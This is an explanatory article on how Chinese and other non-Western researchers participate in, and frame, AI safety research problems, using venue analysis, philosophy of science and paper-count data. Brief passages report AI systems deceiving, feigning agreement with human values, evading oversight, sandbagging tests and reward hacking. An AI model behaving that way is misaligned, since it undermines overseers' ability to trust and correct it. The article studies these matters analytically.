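# The role of Chinese and other non-Western researchers in defining AI safety research problems

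## AI safety research, its venues and the researchers concerned

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The field developed in English, mostly in the United States and Britain, and researchers there named its best-known problems. People in China, Japan, India, Singapore, Brazil, Kenya and many other countries now work on AI safety, but it is less clear how far they also decide what the field counts as a problem. The answer depends partly on how one defines the field, where its work is read, and whom one considers an outsider.

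### Basic terms

The boundary of the field is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers the simplest definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It notes that many researchers and organisations talk as though the field were narrower, often tying it to catastrophes that future systems might cause. A study of a hospital model that misdiagnoses rural patients is AI safety research under the broad definition but not under the narrow one, which would exclude the people who conducted it from a count of AI safety researchers.

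Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. Which models count as frontier keeps changing, and not all of them are American. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 as confirmation that China's frontier models had become globally competitive.

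Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits its developers or users intend. This definition leaves open whose intentions matter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, notes that "misalignment" can refer to the values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

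Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance to commit fraud or break into a network. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a kind of malfunction and also describe a passive form, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions. Evidence on the active form comes largely from AI developers. Singer and colleagues cite company reports of systems that behaved deceptively, feigned agreement with human values or got around oversight, and they describe the evidence as of mid-2025 as growing but inconclusive.

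### How the field got its standard problems

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety research to two writers. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, argued that the outcome of building a superintelligence could be so good or so bad that research on alignment had to come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argued that any superintelligence built by current methods would escape control and kill everyone. Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing the risk of human extinction as a moral priority.

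*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these arguments about machines that did not exist into problems a machine learning student could work on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote it at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, all in the United States. They defined an accident as harmful and unexpected behaviour from a system whose designer intended something else, and they sorted accidents by the point at which the design goes wrong. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office.

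Two of the five problems arise when the designer gives the system the wrong objective. In *negative side effects*, a robot knocks over a vase to clean faster. In *reward hacking*, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision. *Scalable oversight* is a problem when the designer knows the right objective but checking it often is impractical. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. The last two problems concern learning. *Safe exploration* requires the robot to try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and *robustness to distributional shift* requires it not to carry over habits learned in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor.

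The paper also partly specifies what a solution would look like. For side effects, Amodei and colleagues first consider penalising the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between the present state of the world *sᵢ* and its initial state *s₀*. They reject this simple version because a robot under that penalty would resist every change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the future under the robot's plan with the future if it does nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already holding a heavy box. The paper thus turns a worry about machines wrecking things people care about into a question about which baseline and which measure of distance to use. This is an example of problem framing, which means choosing what counts as the problem, which terms describe it and what would count as solving it.

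It is debatable how much the five problems draw on Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Roytburg and Miller connect side effects to Bostrom's story of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive goal-seeking. But Amodei and colleagues wrote that talk of superintelligent agents can become needlessly speculative and that ordinary machine learning supplies enough problems. Some of the material also came from older work elsewhere. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) credits distributional shift to a work of 2009 and safe exploration to one of 2014. Much of the 2016 paper's contribution was a list of problems, which remained in use. The gridworlds, small artificial environments for testing learning agents, covered several of the same problems. Two learning algorithms did well on the reward they received but failed the tests in which that reward differed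 from what the designer wanted.

The list of problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also reached China. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, joined colleagues in publishing an article on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. The article cited *Concrete Problems* and took its outline of alignment methods from Bostrom's book. In October 2026 *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter that Concordia AI publishes from Beijing, reported how the Chinese company DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking, one of the listed problems, in AI agents.

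The research agenda has changed since the cleaning robot example. Bengio and colleagues deal mostly with large language models and the agents built on them. They ask whether these systems help attackers, whether they deliberately underperform in tests, and how to protect models whose weights anyone can download. Several of the 2016 terms are still in everyday use, however.

### Where problems gain standing

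A research problem becomes established when other people study it, build tests for it and fund work on it. This happens in several kinds of venue, nearly all of which use English as their working language.

| Venue | Examples | Language | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning conferences | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI | English | Mostly American non-profit organisers; host cities vary |
| Preprint server | arXiv | English, or another language with a full English translation | United States |
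| Laboratory reports | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek | Mostly English | San Francisco, London, Hangzhou |
| Online forums | LessWrong, AI Alignment Forum, Effective Altruism Forum | English | United States and Britain |
| Fellowships | MATS, SPAR | English | Berkeley, London, online |
| Government safety institutes | Britain, United States, Japan, China's CnAISDA | National languages at home, mostly English abroad | The countries concerned |
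| Chinese conferences and standards bodies | World AI Conference, TC260 | Chinese, with English at international sessions | Shanghai, Beijing |

Researchers earn the most academic credit at conferences. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reports that in 2021 AI safety still had no conference of its own and relied on workshops and panels at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. The field has since gained specialist meetings, but the big conferences still matter most for a career. NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris.

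Researchers who study the field also count conference papers, so their results depend on which conferences they include. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences, including the regional meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics for the Americas and for Europe, but not the one for Asia and the Pacific. They found that 83% of co-authorship ties were within safety or within ethics, rather than between the two. A researcher who works on discrimination, or on poor performance in a minority language, is therefore likely to publish with ethics scholars rather than with those who set the safety agenda.

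Most papers appear first on arXiv, a free server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Since February 2026, arXiv has required a full English text, where previously an English abstract was enough. According to Slator, a site on the translation industry, it made the change because its volunteer moderators cannot read every language and because English makes papers more widely accessible. The immediate effect is small, since only about 1% of submissions were in other languages, according to a *Nature* report relayed by Slashdot. In the same report, the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council calls AI translation "good but not good enough", so authors who use it still have to check the result.

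Laboratory reports carry weight because the companies have the models. A developer's account of how it tested a new system can bring a behaviour to the field's attention within days, without any outside referee. Bengio and colleagues note that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out what a company will do when its models reach given levels of capability. Chinese developers publish technical reports in English too, and Bengio and colleagues cite those on DeepSeek-V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

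The forums and fellowships are unique to this field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. A 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues studied that ecosystem through its web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the ethnography as finding that the community gets its influence from close-knit networks and shared jargon, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and risks groupthink.

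Newcomers often enter the field through MATS or SPAR, which pair them with a mentor for a first project. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, recommends both. It also lists institutes with fellowships or visitor programmes, including ARC, CHAI, Constellation and FAR AI, all four in Berkeley, California. Mentors usually give newcomers a problem, or at least a sense of which problems are worth working on, so where the mentors are based matters more than the small size of the programmes would suggest. Who can join depends on cost, visas and language.

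Government safety institutes are the newest venue. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and by February 2025 ten jurisdictions had one. Singer and colleagues point out that the institutes' mission loosened as their number grew, as when France and India announced theirs in January 2025 and neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in Paris the following month, returned to the subject of catastrophic risk. It is a network of existing bodies, and its main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself.

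China also has a large domestic venue, the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety in 2025. The conference mixes industry, diplomacy and research, and a talk there does not count towards a scientific career the way a NeurIPS paper does.

### The main Chinese institutions

The same few researchers recur in accounts of Chinese work on AI safety, and some are much closer to the state than others.

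- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research laboratory that builds models and also evaluates them for dangerous capabilities.
- Peking University has a group on alignment, around Yang Yaodong, that led a long English-language survey of the subject in 2023.
- Tsinghua University, in Beijing, is the centre of CnAISDA, which uses a Tsinghua address. Its best-known figures are the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying.
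- The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, employs Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics and also directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing.
- Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise for AI safety and governance, as its own Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, puts it. It publishes in English as well as Chinese, and much of what foreigners know about Chinese safety work comes through it.
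- CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a research institute under the industry ministry. It runs safety assessments for which Chinese companies can register, according to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations.
- TC260 is an official committee for technical standards. Its documents speak of *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security, and in September 2026 Concordia AI reported on the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

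The list includes scientists, advisers and regulators, who define research problems in different ways. TC260 can issue a standard that requires or encourages companies to test for something, while researchers at Peking University have to persuade other researchers through their papers that it is worth testing for.

### The label "non-Western"

Here, "non-Western researcher" means someone based at an institution outside North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Mexico is counted as part of Latin America, so researchers there are included. The term refers to where people work, not their nationality or ancestry, partly because papers list authors' affiliations but rarely their nationalities. A better reason is that an employer provides money, computing power and colleagues, and affects which legal limits apply, all of which strongly influence the problems a researcher can take up.

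Because researchers are classified here by where they work, a Chinese national at an American university counts as Western. This hides the role of people educated in China in American laboratories, and a reader interested in talent would want a different measure. The choice is easier to defend for problem framing, because such a researcher applies to American funders and answers American reviewers. A researcher's classification can also change with a move. Andrew Yao taught at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, and became non-Western in this sense when he moved to Tsinghua in 2004.

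Classifying researchers by affiliation also makes a British researcher in Singapore non-Western, which is sometimes misleading. If he arrived last year and works on problems he brought from London, his papers count toward Singapore's total even though the problems were framed in London. The label fits reasonably well if he has spent ten years studying how models handle Malay and Tamil. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the content of the work, because the affiliation is the same in both.

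Japan's AI Safety Institute fits the label "non-Western" least well of the three. The Japanese government set it up in February 2024, three months after Britain and the United States announced theirs. It counts as non-Western because it is in Tokyo, but Japan belongs to the G7, is an American ally and took part in most of the talks where rich democracies worked out their approach to AI. Japan's position has little in common with that of Rwanda or even China, which the label also includes. Among the countries that nominated advisers to Bengio and colleagues, the label would also cover Israel, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. A figure for "non-Western" participation therefore means little unless the reader knows which countries it counts.

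## Taking part in research and defining its problems

Researchers participate in a field when they publish papers, sign statements, hold seats or attend meetings, regardless of who defined the problems they work on. Participation is fairly easy to count because papers list their authors and conferences list their speakers. Influence over how problems are defined is harder to see, since two researchers can publish equally often at the same conference even though one wrote the test that the other is trying to pass.

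### Four degrees of influence

The examples below use negative side effects, the problem of the cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to finish sooner.

| Degree | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Attends, signs or co-writes | Joins a panel on side effects |
| Problem-solving | Answers a question that others stated | Trains a robot that cleans just as fast and leaves the vase standing |
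| Reframing | Changes how others state or measure a known problem | Persuades others to compare the robot's effects with what would happen if it did nothing, not with the room as it was at first |
| Agenda-setting | Changes which problems others think worth studying | Gets side effects onto the field's list, or off it |

Presence and problem-solving both count as participation, but only reframing and agenda-setting define problems. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do research, calls problem selection "categorically different" from problem solving. Selecting a problem requires judgement about its theoretical significance and tractability, what a community needs and what the available resources allow. A researcher may be excellent at solving problems but have no say in selecting them.

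The degrees do not rank merit, and nobody has to pass through them in order. A proof that answers someone else's hard question may be worth more than ten new questions. A foundation officer who has never written a paper can set a research agenda by announcing a grant programme.

### A test with three questions

Three questions help to place a contribution:

1. Who first stated the problem in this form?
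2. Did others change what they study or measure because of it?
3. Would the field's agenda differ without it?

The words "in this form" are needed because most problems existed in earlier forms, as distributional shift and safe exploration did before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed them in 2016.

A citation is weak evidence that a contribution changed how others define a research problem, because an author can cite a paper in passing and carry on as before. A new benchmark, a revised definition or a call for funding is better evidence, provided that it came after the contribution and shows some trace of it, such as an acknowledgement or a borrowed term.

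Nobody can directly test whether the agenda would differ without a given contribution, but it helps to check whether other groups were close to the same idea and how much later it would probably have appeared otherwise.

If a researcher was the first to state a problem but nobody took it up, it remains a proposal. If others changed their methods but the list of problems would have been much the same without the researcher, the researcher reframed a problem. Positive answers to all three questions indicate agenda-setting. People can also set an agenda with problems that others stated, as funders often do, so it is best to record the three answers separately.

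### A worked example

Suppose Nasrin Akter, an invented computer scientist at a university in Dhaka, Bangladesh, attends a workshop on AI and privacy in Vancouver. So far she is only present. Back home, her group uses a standard test from California that measures how often an attacker with a separate account can get an AI assistant to reveal what another user told it. Her defence cuts the rate from 20% to 5%, which counts as problem-solving.

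While running the test, Akter notices that it treats each account as one person. Many families she knows share one phone. A woman may ask the assistant how to leave her violent husband, and that evening he may pick up the phone and ask it about earlier conversations. Even if the assistant tells him, the Californian test records no leak, because nobody has broken into the account. Akter publishes a paper that defines "household leakage" as disclosure to a different speaker on the same account, along with 300 test conversations in Bengali and English.

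Akter gets the credit for stating the problem in this form, though a search turns up an older article that deserves some credit too. It described smart speakers that read out one family member's shopping list to another. The article treated this as a nuisance, contained no test and did not consider assistants that remember what people tell them in confidence.

Three years later, 40 papers cite hers, 34 of them only in a list of privacy risks. The other six report a change: two companies now test new models with a second speaker, three university groups have extended her conversations to other languages, and the Californian team has split "user" into account holder and speaker. One of the companies had started doing so before her paper appeared, which leaves five cases of uptake.

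The research agenda would probably not look very different without Akter. It already included privacy leaks, and a group in São Paulo had a similar test ready four months after hers. She therefore reframed a known problem. Showing that she set the agenda would require more, such as evidence that her paper led funders who had paid only for work on outside attackers to open a programme on harm within households.

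Small changes to the story would change the conclusion without changing the number of papers Akter published. If all 40 papers had only listed household leakage, it would have remained a proposal. If a Californian company had independently published the same idea a year later, and everyone had adopted the company's version, the problem would have entered the field, but not through Akter's work in Dhaka.

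### Longino's four norms for a critical community

Akter found an assumption that nobody had thought to defend, that one account means one person. Such assumptions are central to the American philosopher Helen Longino's account of scientific knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), she holds that data alone cannot support one theory to the exclusion of every alternative. Researchers connect data to theory through background assumptions, some of which they have no evidence for. The only check on such assumptions is criticism, from within the community or from other communities. Longino therefore proposes norms for communities as well as individual scientists. She asks for public venues for criticism, uptake of criticism, publicly accessible standards and tempered equality of intellectual authority.

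The norm on venues requires that critics be able to publish where AI safety researchers read, and get an answer there. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities, classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. It found 97.1% of them at machine learning and language processing venues, and 63 at the three ethics venues it covered. A researcher who interviews people affected by AI and publishes at an ethics venue is therefore unlikely to meet many safety researchers there.

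Uptake, in Longino's sense, requires a community's beliefs to change over time in response to criticism, and critics to take account of the replies. Revising a criticized benchmark, or giving reasons for not revising it, would be evidence that AI safety meets this norm. If critics raised the same objection year after year and got no answer and no change in the tests, that would be evidence of a breach. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, points out that judging uptake takes time and specialist knowledge, and that anyone who dislikes the verdict can dispute its choice of studies and its definition of uptake. The same disputes could arise over Akter's five cases.

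Standards are public when an outsider can learn the rules by which the field judges work and appeal to them. Published grading criteria would help meet this norm, and a company that announced a safety result but kept its test secret would break it. Public standards can still admit little of a critic's evidence. According to *Whose Safety?*, 93.8% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, against 68.5% of ethics papers. Only about one safety paper in a hundred involves research on people, and even fewer use evidence from deployed systems (0.8%) or carry out an audit (0.4%). Akter's 300 test conversations would suit a field like this, but a year of interviews with families in Dhaka might not. Opinion may be shifting. Experts who took part in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) agreed that research aims in AI safety and ethics are moving from hypothetical problems towards how people and AI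 systems interact, but the study also found that disciplines differ over research on people. The norm is also partly circular, because a community needs shared standards to judge criticism, and those standards may be what the critic wants to change.

Tempered equality means that every perspective starts out with a capacity to contribute, though its holders can lose their standing if they do not respond to criticism. It does not make everyone equally expert. Researchers could test for it by sending referees the same paper under a Berkeley address and a Dhaka address. For now there are mostly warnings. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* quotes Williams, who fears that deference to status in the alignment community could "throttle paradigm-breaking ideas".

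Philosophers disagree about how much this norm demands. Hicks describes a formal reading, which requires only that no member have greater privileges than another. Rolin reads it as also ruling out ideologies that deny people intellectual authority because of their social identity. Open submission to a conference would satisfy the formal reading but might not satisfy Rolin's. Longino also wants communities to cultivate dissenters, which has raised the question of whether they must cultivate racist scientists. Hicks answers that communities should marginalise such scientists on moral grounds, however well they respond to criticism.

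### Kitcher on how science should choose its problems

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, asks which lines of research a society ought to pursue. He denies that problems are significant in themselves. In *The Third Way*, Kitcher (2002) compares scientific representations to maps. A map has to match the ground, but its users' concerns determine what it includes and how accurate it must be. For example, a motorway map without errors can still be useless to a walker.

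Kitcher describes his ideal, well-ordered science, through an imaginary meeting of people with different preferences. Scientists tell them which projects are feasible and what would probably follow from each. The participants learn what the others need, revise their own wishes and try to agree on a list of research projects and the support each should get. Science is well ordered when actual research matches the list. Larroulet Philippi (2019) stresses in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* that the meeting represents every human perspective, across all countries and including people not yet born. Kitcher considers a real conversation of this kind impossible and does not want anyone to convene one. Applied to AI safety, the ideal would give weight to families in Dhaka who share a phone, whether or not any researcher in Dhaka publishes.

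Kitcher's main example comes from medicine, where critics complain that research disproportionately emphasizes treatments that mostly benefit well-off patients (the "10/90 gap"). He thinks the imaginary meeting would adopt a fair-share principle under which, tractability aside, each disease should receive research in proportion to the suffering it causes.

Kitcher also distinguishes two problems that a narrow group of researchers can cause. In what he calls the Millian problem, after John Stuart Mill, the correct hypothesis is missing because the people likely to think of it are absent. For example, before the 1970s, researchers studying primate dominance focused on aggression between males. Women who then entered the field showed that apparently subordinate males could reproduce successfully by befriending females. In the Interest problem, the accepted results are correct but serve only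 some people's concerns, as when medical researchers neglect infectious diseases that kill many poor people.

Solving the Millian problem requires researchers with different points of view, while solving the Interest problem requires funding bodies that can no longer ignore distant people. Once a foundation in London knew that household leakage existed, it could in principle fund work on it without any new authors from Bangladesh. But someone has to notice the problem first, and Akter was well placed to do so.

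The ideal faces serious objections. Larroulet Philippi argues that nobody can know what the imaginary meeting would decide, so nobody can compare actual research with its list. Even the fair-share principle does not follow from the set-up, since the participants might prefer to favour the worst-off or to give equal effort to each disease. Arnon Keren goes further in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (2013) and argues that there is no reason to adopt the ideal at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the proposal works at best where most research is publicly funded. AI safety work inside companies fits that condition poorly. A review in American Scientist contrasts Kitcher with the physicist Richard Feynman, for whom an important problem was one whose solution sheds unexpected light on others. On that view, choosing problems is a matter of good taste, which only some scientists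 have, rather than of democracy.

These objections count against the ideal itself more than against comparisons. Larroulet Philippi cites the economist Amartya Sen, who holds that people can recognise an improvement in justice without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. Similarly, people can judge that a privacy test is better if it covers shared phones, even without a complete list of what AI safety should study.

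### Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice

Researchers may also state a good problem and be ignored. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as knowers, and distinguishes two kinds.

Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, begins with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects Ripley of killing her fiancé because Ripley has rings that her fiancé had said he would never take off. The fiancé's father dismisses this as female intuition. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice, rather than an innocent mistake, leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. A referee who doubts Akter's paper because 300 conversations are too few does her no injustice, even if he is mistaken. A referee who doubts it because of her address or her unidiomatic English does, though his report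 might be identical to the first referee's.

In a 2013 survey of the literature on peer review, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lee and colleagues report documented bias by language, nationality and prestige, among other things. The survey covers science in general, so it makes such bias plausible in AI safety but does not establish it.

Prejudice can also give a speaker too much credibility. Fricker mentions accent, which can change how much a listener believes someone, especially in a single conversation. She treats too little credibility as the central case, but where papers compete for a limited number of places, undue trust in a famous laboratory also disadvantages its competitors. Power can also operate without any particular person exercising it. Fricker's example is a group whose members do not vote because they think people like them are not political. A student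 in Dhaka who never submits to NeurIPS because "people like us" do not publish there is in a similar position, even though no referee has treated her badly.

The other kind, hermeneutical injustice, concerns missing concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of post-partum depression before medicine recognised it. Husbands, doctors and friends had no category for what women with the condition described, and treated them with suspicion. In the Dhaka story, a woman whose husband had learned of her plans from the assistant might find only "hacked account" and "wrong answer" on the company's complaint form. Even if the company believed her, that would not help much, because neither category fits and she needs the concept that Akter later supplies.

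Fricker's diagnosis of injustice applies when people lack a shared concept because their group has had too little part in forming the common stock of concepts. Some gaps between vocabularies are not injustices. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, is hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security".

The two kinds of injustice can affect the three-question test at different points. A credibility deficit can keep other researchers from taking up a problem that someone has already stated, whereas a missing concept can keep anyone from stating the problem in the first place. A lack of uptake does not prove either injustice, since the paper may be weak.

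### Whether the technology settles the agenda

One may object that the problems of a technical field follow from the technology, regardless of who works on it. An agent with a faulty reward will exploit it in Hangzhou just as it would in San Francisco, and DeepSeek also works on reward hacking. On this view, competent researchers anywhere would arrive at the same list of problems, so it hardly matters who wrote it first.

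The history of the field fits both this view and its opposite. Roytburg and Miller trace later work on alignment, AI control (constraining harmful behaviour) and interpretability (examining a model's inner workings) to the 2016 list. Perhaps a few people's choices in 2016 steered everyone who came after them, or perhaps any group that built the models would have had to do the same work. The dispute is about the test's third question, whether the agenda would differ without the contribution, and the answer may vary by problem.

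Facts about models do not settle which harms to study first. Suppose that household leakage leads to 2,000 deaths a year worldwide, and that an epidemic started with a model's help would kill 10 million people. The expected deaths per year from the two harms are equal if the yearly probability of such an epidemic is 1 in 5,000. A researcher who puts that probability at 1 in 1,000 expects 10,000 deaths a year from epidemics and works on preventing them, while a colleague who puts it at 1 in 50,000 expects 200 and works on household leakage. Both may accept every test result about the model, because those results do not determine the probability of an epidemic.

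A good record so far does not establish *p* either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Even researchers who agreed on *p* could disagree about whether to prioritize the worst-off or the harm they have the best chance of preventing.

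Research also varies more than the objection would predict. Safety and ethics researchers face the same models but mostly study different things. *Whose Safety?* assigns 72% of safety papers to just three areas: interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Researchers may choose these areas partly because they are convenient. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* contrasts demand-pull, where a need prompts the research, with technology-push, where researchers have a tool and look for problems that suit it. The tools of machine learning are better suited to studying benchmarks and model internals than family quarrels over a phone.

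This evidence shows that discipline affects which problems researchers choose, but it does not show that country does. A computer scientist in Beijing may well choose the same problems as one in Berkeley who learned from the same textbooks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites several studies by researchers who think that location does matter, and that the AI research community is likely to neglect many challenges in India and other non-Western places. The effect of location probably depends on the problem. Any laboratory would want to know whether its model behaves differently when it detects a test, but researchers in places where families share phones are more likely to ask whether a privacy test should assume one person per phone.

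## What paper counts and tracking reports show about participation

Two organisations publish regular counts of AI safety papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts safety papers from all countries, while Concordia AI counts only Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. Both find rapid growth in China, but their totals differ greatly because they count different things.

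### How ETO finds safety papers

ETO maintains a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles from five sources, including arXiv. It publishes figures from the database in its Research Almanac, a website with a page for each research topic. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* of the database describes how it picks out safety papers:

1. ETO merges duplicate records of the same article.
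2. A model trained on arXiv's subject tags selects the AI papers among articles since 2010 that have an English title or abstract.
3. Staff members read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and labelled each as safety research or not. Other researchers labelled 256 of these papers independently, and the judgements agreed for 75%.
4. ETO developed 83 rough rules for recognising a safety paper. Of these, 69 match words, venues or years, and 14 use groups of papers with similar wording.
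5. The rules supplied provisional labels for these papers and 15,000 others. ETO trained a classifier on the labels and ran it on all the English-language AI papers.

ETO then checked the classifier against the staff's own labels. Of the papers the classifier marked as safety research, 73.1% were correctly marked (its precision), and it found 79.8% of all the safety papers (its recall). At these rates, if a field had 1,000 safety papers, the classifier would list about 1,092 papers, including 798 safety papers and 294 others. The total would be only 9% too high, even though more than a quarter of the listed papers would be misclassified.

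National shares may be inaccurate because keyword rules may make more errors on papers from some countries than from others. The rules work less well on papers that describe a safety problem in unusual terms, and researchers who trained outside the English-speaking field may be more likely to write such papers.

The labels use a broad definition of safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* describes it as research that aims to make AI systems do their job in real use with few harmful side effects. This includes alignment and the control of AI systems, as well as explainability, unwanted bias and resistance to noisy data. A paper on a road-sign detector that fails in fog therefore counts the same as one on loss of control.

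The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) assigns articles to countries using the organisations that authors list on them. An article counts once for every country in which at least one author works, according to ETO's *Documentation* of the Almanac. For example, an article by two researchers in Texas and one in Tokyo adds one to the American total and one to the Japanese total.

ETO counts a whole paper for every country with an author on it, which favors countries that contribute few of the authors. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) instead divides the credit in proportion to each country's authors. If a paper has four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France, Hung gives the United States four sixths of a paper and the other two countries one sixth each. ETO's national shares also overlap, so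 adding the American and Chinese shares counts papers with authors in both countries twice.

### ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024

ETO finds 11,829 safety articles with an author in the United States, or 21% of the world total, and 6,772 with an author in China, or 12%. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while Chinese output grew by 365%. Germany, Britain and India follow with 2,300 to 2,600 articles each. India's output grew by 1,481%, from a very small base. Japan is tenth with 931, and no African or Latin American country is in the top ten.

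Because these totals cover the whole period, they understate China's recent position. If each country's output had grown at a steady rate, the United States would have published about 2,500 safety articles in 2024 and China about 2,100. The actual yearly figures may differ, and ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be incomplete.

The gap between the two countries also depends on the denominator. The table uses the Emerging Technology Observatory's counts of safety papers and of all AI papers for the same years.

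| Measure, 2019–2024 | United States | China | India | US figure divided by Chinese figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all safety papers | 21% | 12% | 4% | 1.7 |
| Share of the most-cited tenth of safety papers | 30% | 16% | 2% | 1.8 |
| Share of the country's safety papers that reach the most-cited tenth | 13.9% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 1.0 |
| Safety papers as a share of the country's AI papers | 4.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.1 |

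The last row shows the share of each country's AI papers that concern safety, which is 11,829 of 261,681 for the United States and 6,772 of 459,932 for China. The American share is about three times as high. This could mean that Chinese AI researchers care less about safety, but it may also reflect the large amount of applied work China publishes. State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, has 1,834 AI papers, more than Meta. Papers on managing power lines lower China's safety share without reducing the amount of safety research it does.

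China's share of papers also varies across other areas of AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that China accounts for 19% of papers on autonomous systems, slightly more than the United States, and 15% of papers on AI in medicine, compared with 21% for the United States. China's 12% share of safety papers is low compared with its 25% share of all AI papers, but it is only three percentage points below its share in medicine.

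A safety paper from China is about as likely to be in the most-cited tenth as one from the United States. Tsinghua has more papers in that group than any other organisation, with 145 against 126 for Carnegie Mellon. Singapore's share is higher than either country's. It has 165 papers in the group but fewer safety papers in total than Japan, so more than one in six of its papers is in the most-cited tenth. US safety papers have more citations on average, at 48.1 per paper against 35.5 for China. Among papers in the most-cited tenth, Carnegie Mellon's average more than twice as many citations as Tsinghua's.

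ETO has published three sets of these shares. The earlier two, which people still quote, appeared in *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*.

| Years covered | US, all safety papers | China, all safety papers | US, most-cited tenth | China, most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

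At least part of the American decline in the table must come from changes in the data, so the table is not evidence that American research collapsed. The earliest analysis found about 30,000 safety papers, of which 40%, or 12,000, were American. That is slightly more than the American total for 2019–2024. Since American output was growing, a period that starts and ends two years later should contain more American papers. In *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the Emerging Technology Observatory reports that it replaced its records of authors' institutions, which lowered some counts. It also dropped Web of Science, a commercial index, and with it about 7% of publications, though it found that loss fairly even across regions. The 44% and 18% come from a different version of the database than the 21% and 12%, so they are not directly comparable.

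### What the English filter leaves out

The Almanac excludes every article without an English title or abstract. A Chinese article with an English summary can be counted only if the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has the journal in its database, and many journals from China are missing. Earlier versions covered them better, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access, which ETO attributes to Chinese policies. ETO warns users not to draw firm conclusions about China's total output. It adds in *The state of global AI research* that Chinese organisations' counts of AI papers would probably be higher if articles in Chinese were included.

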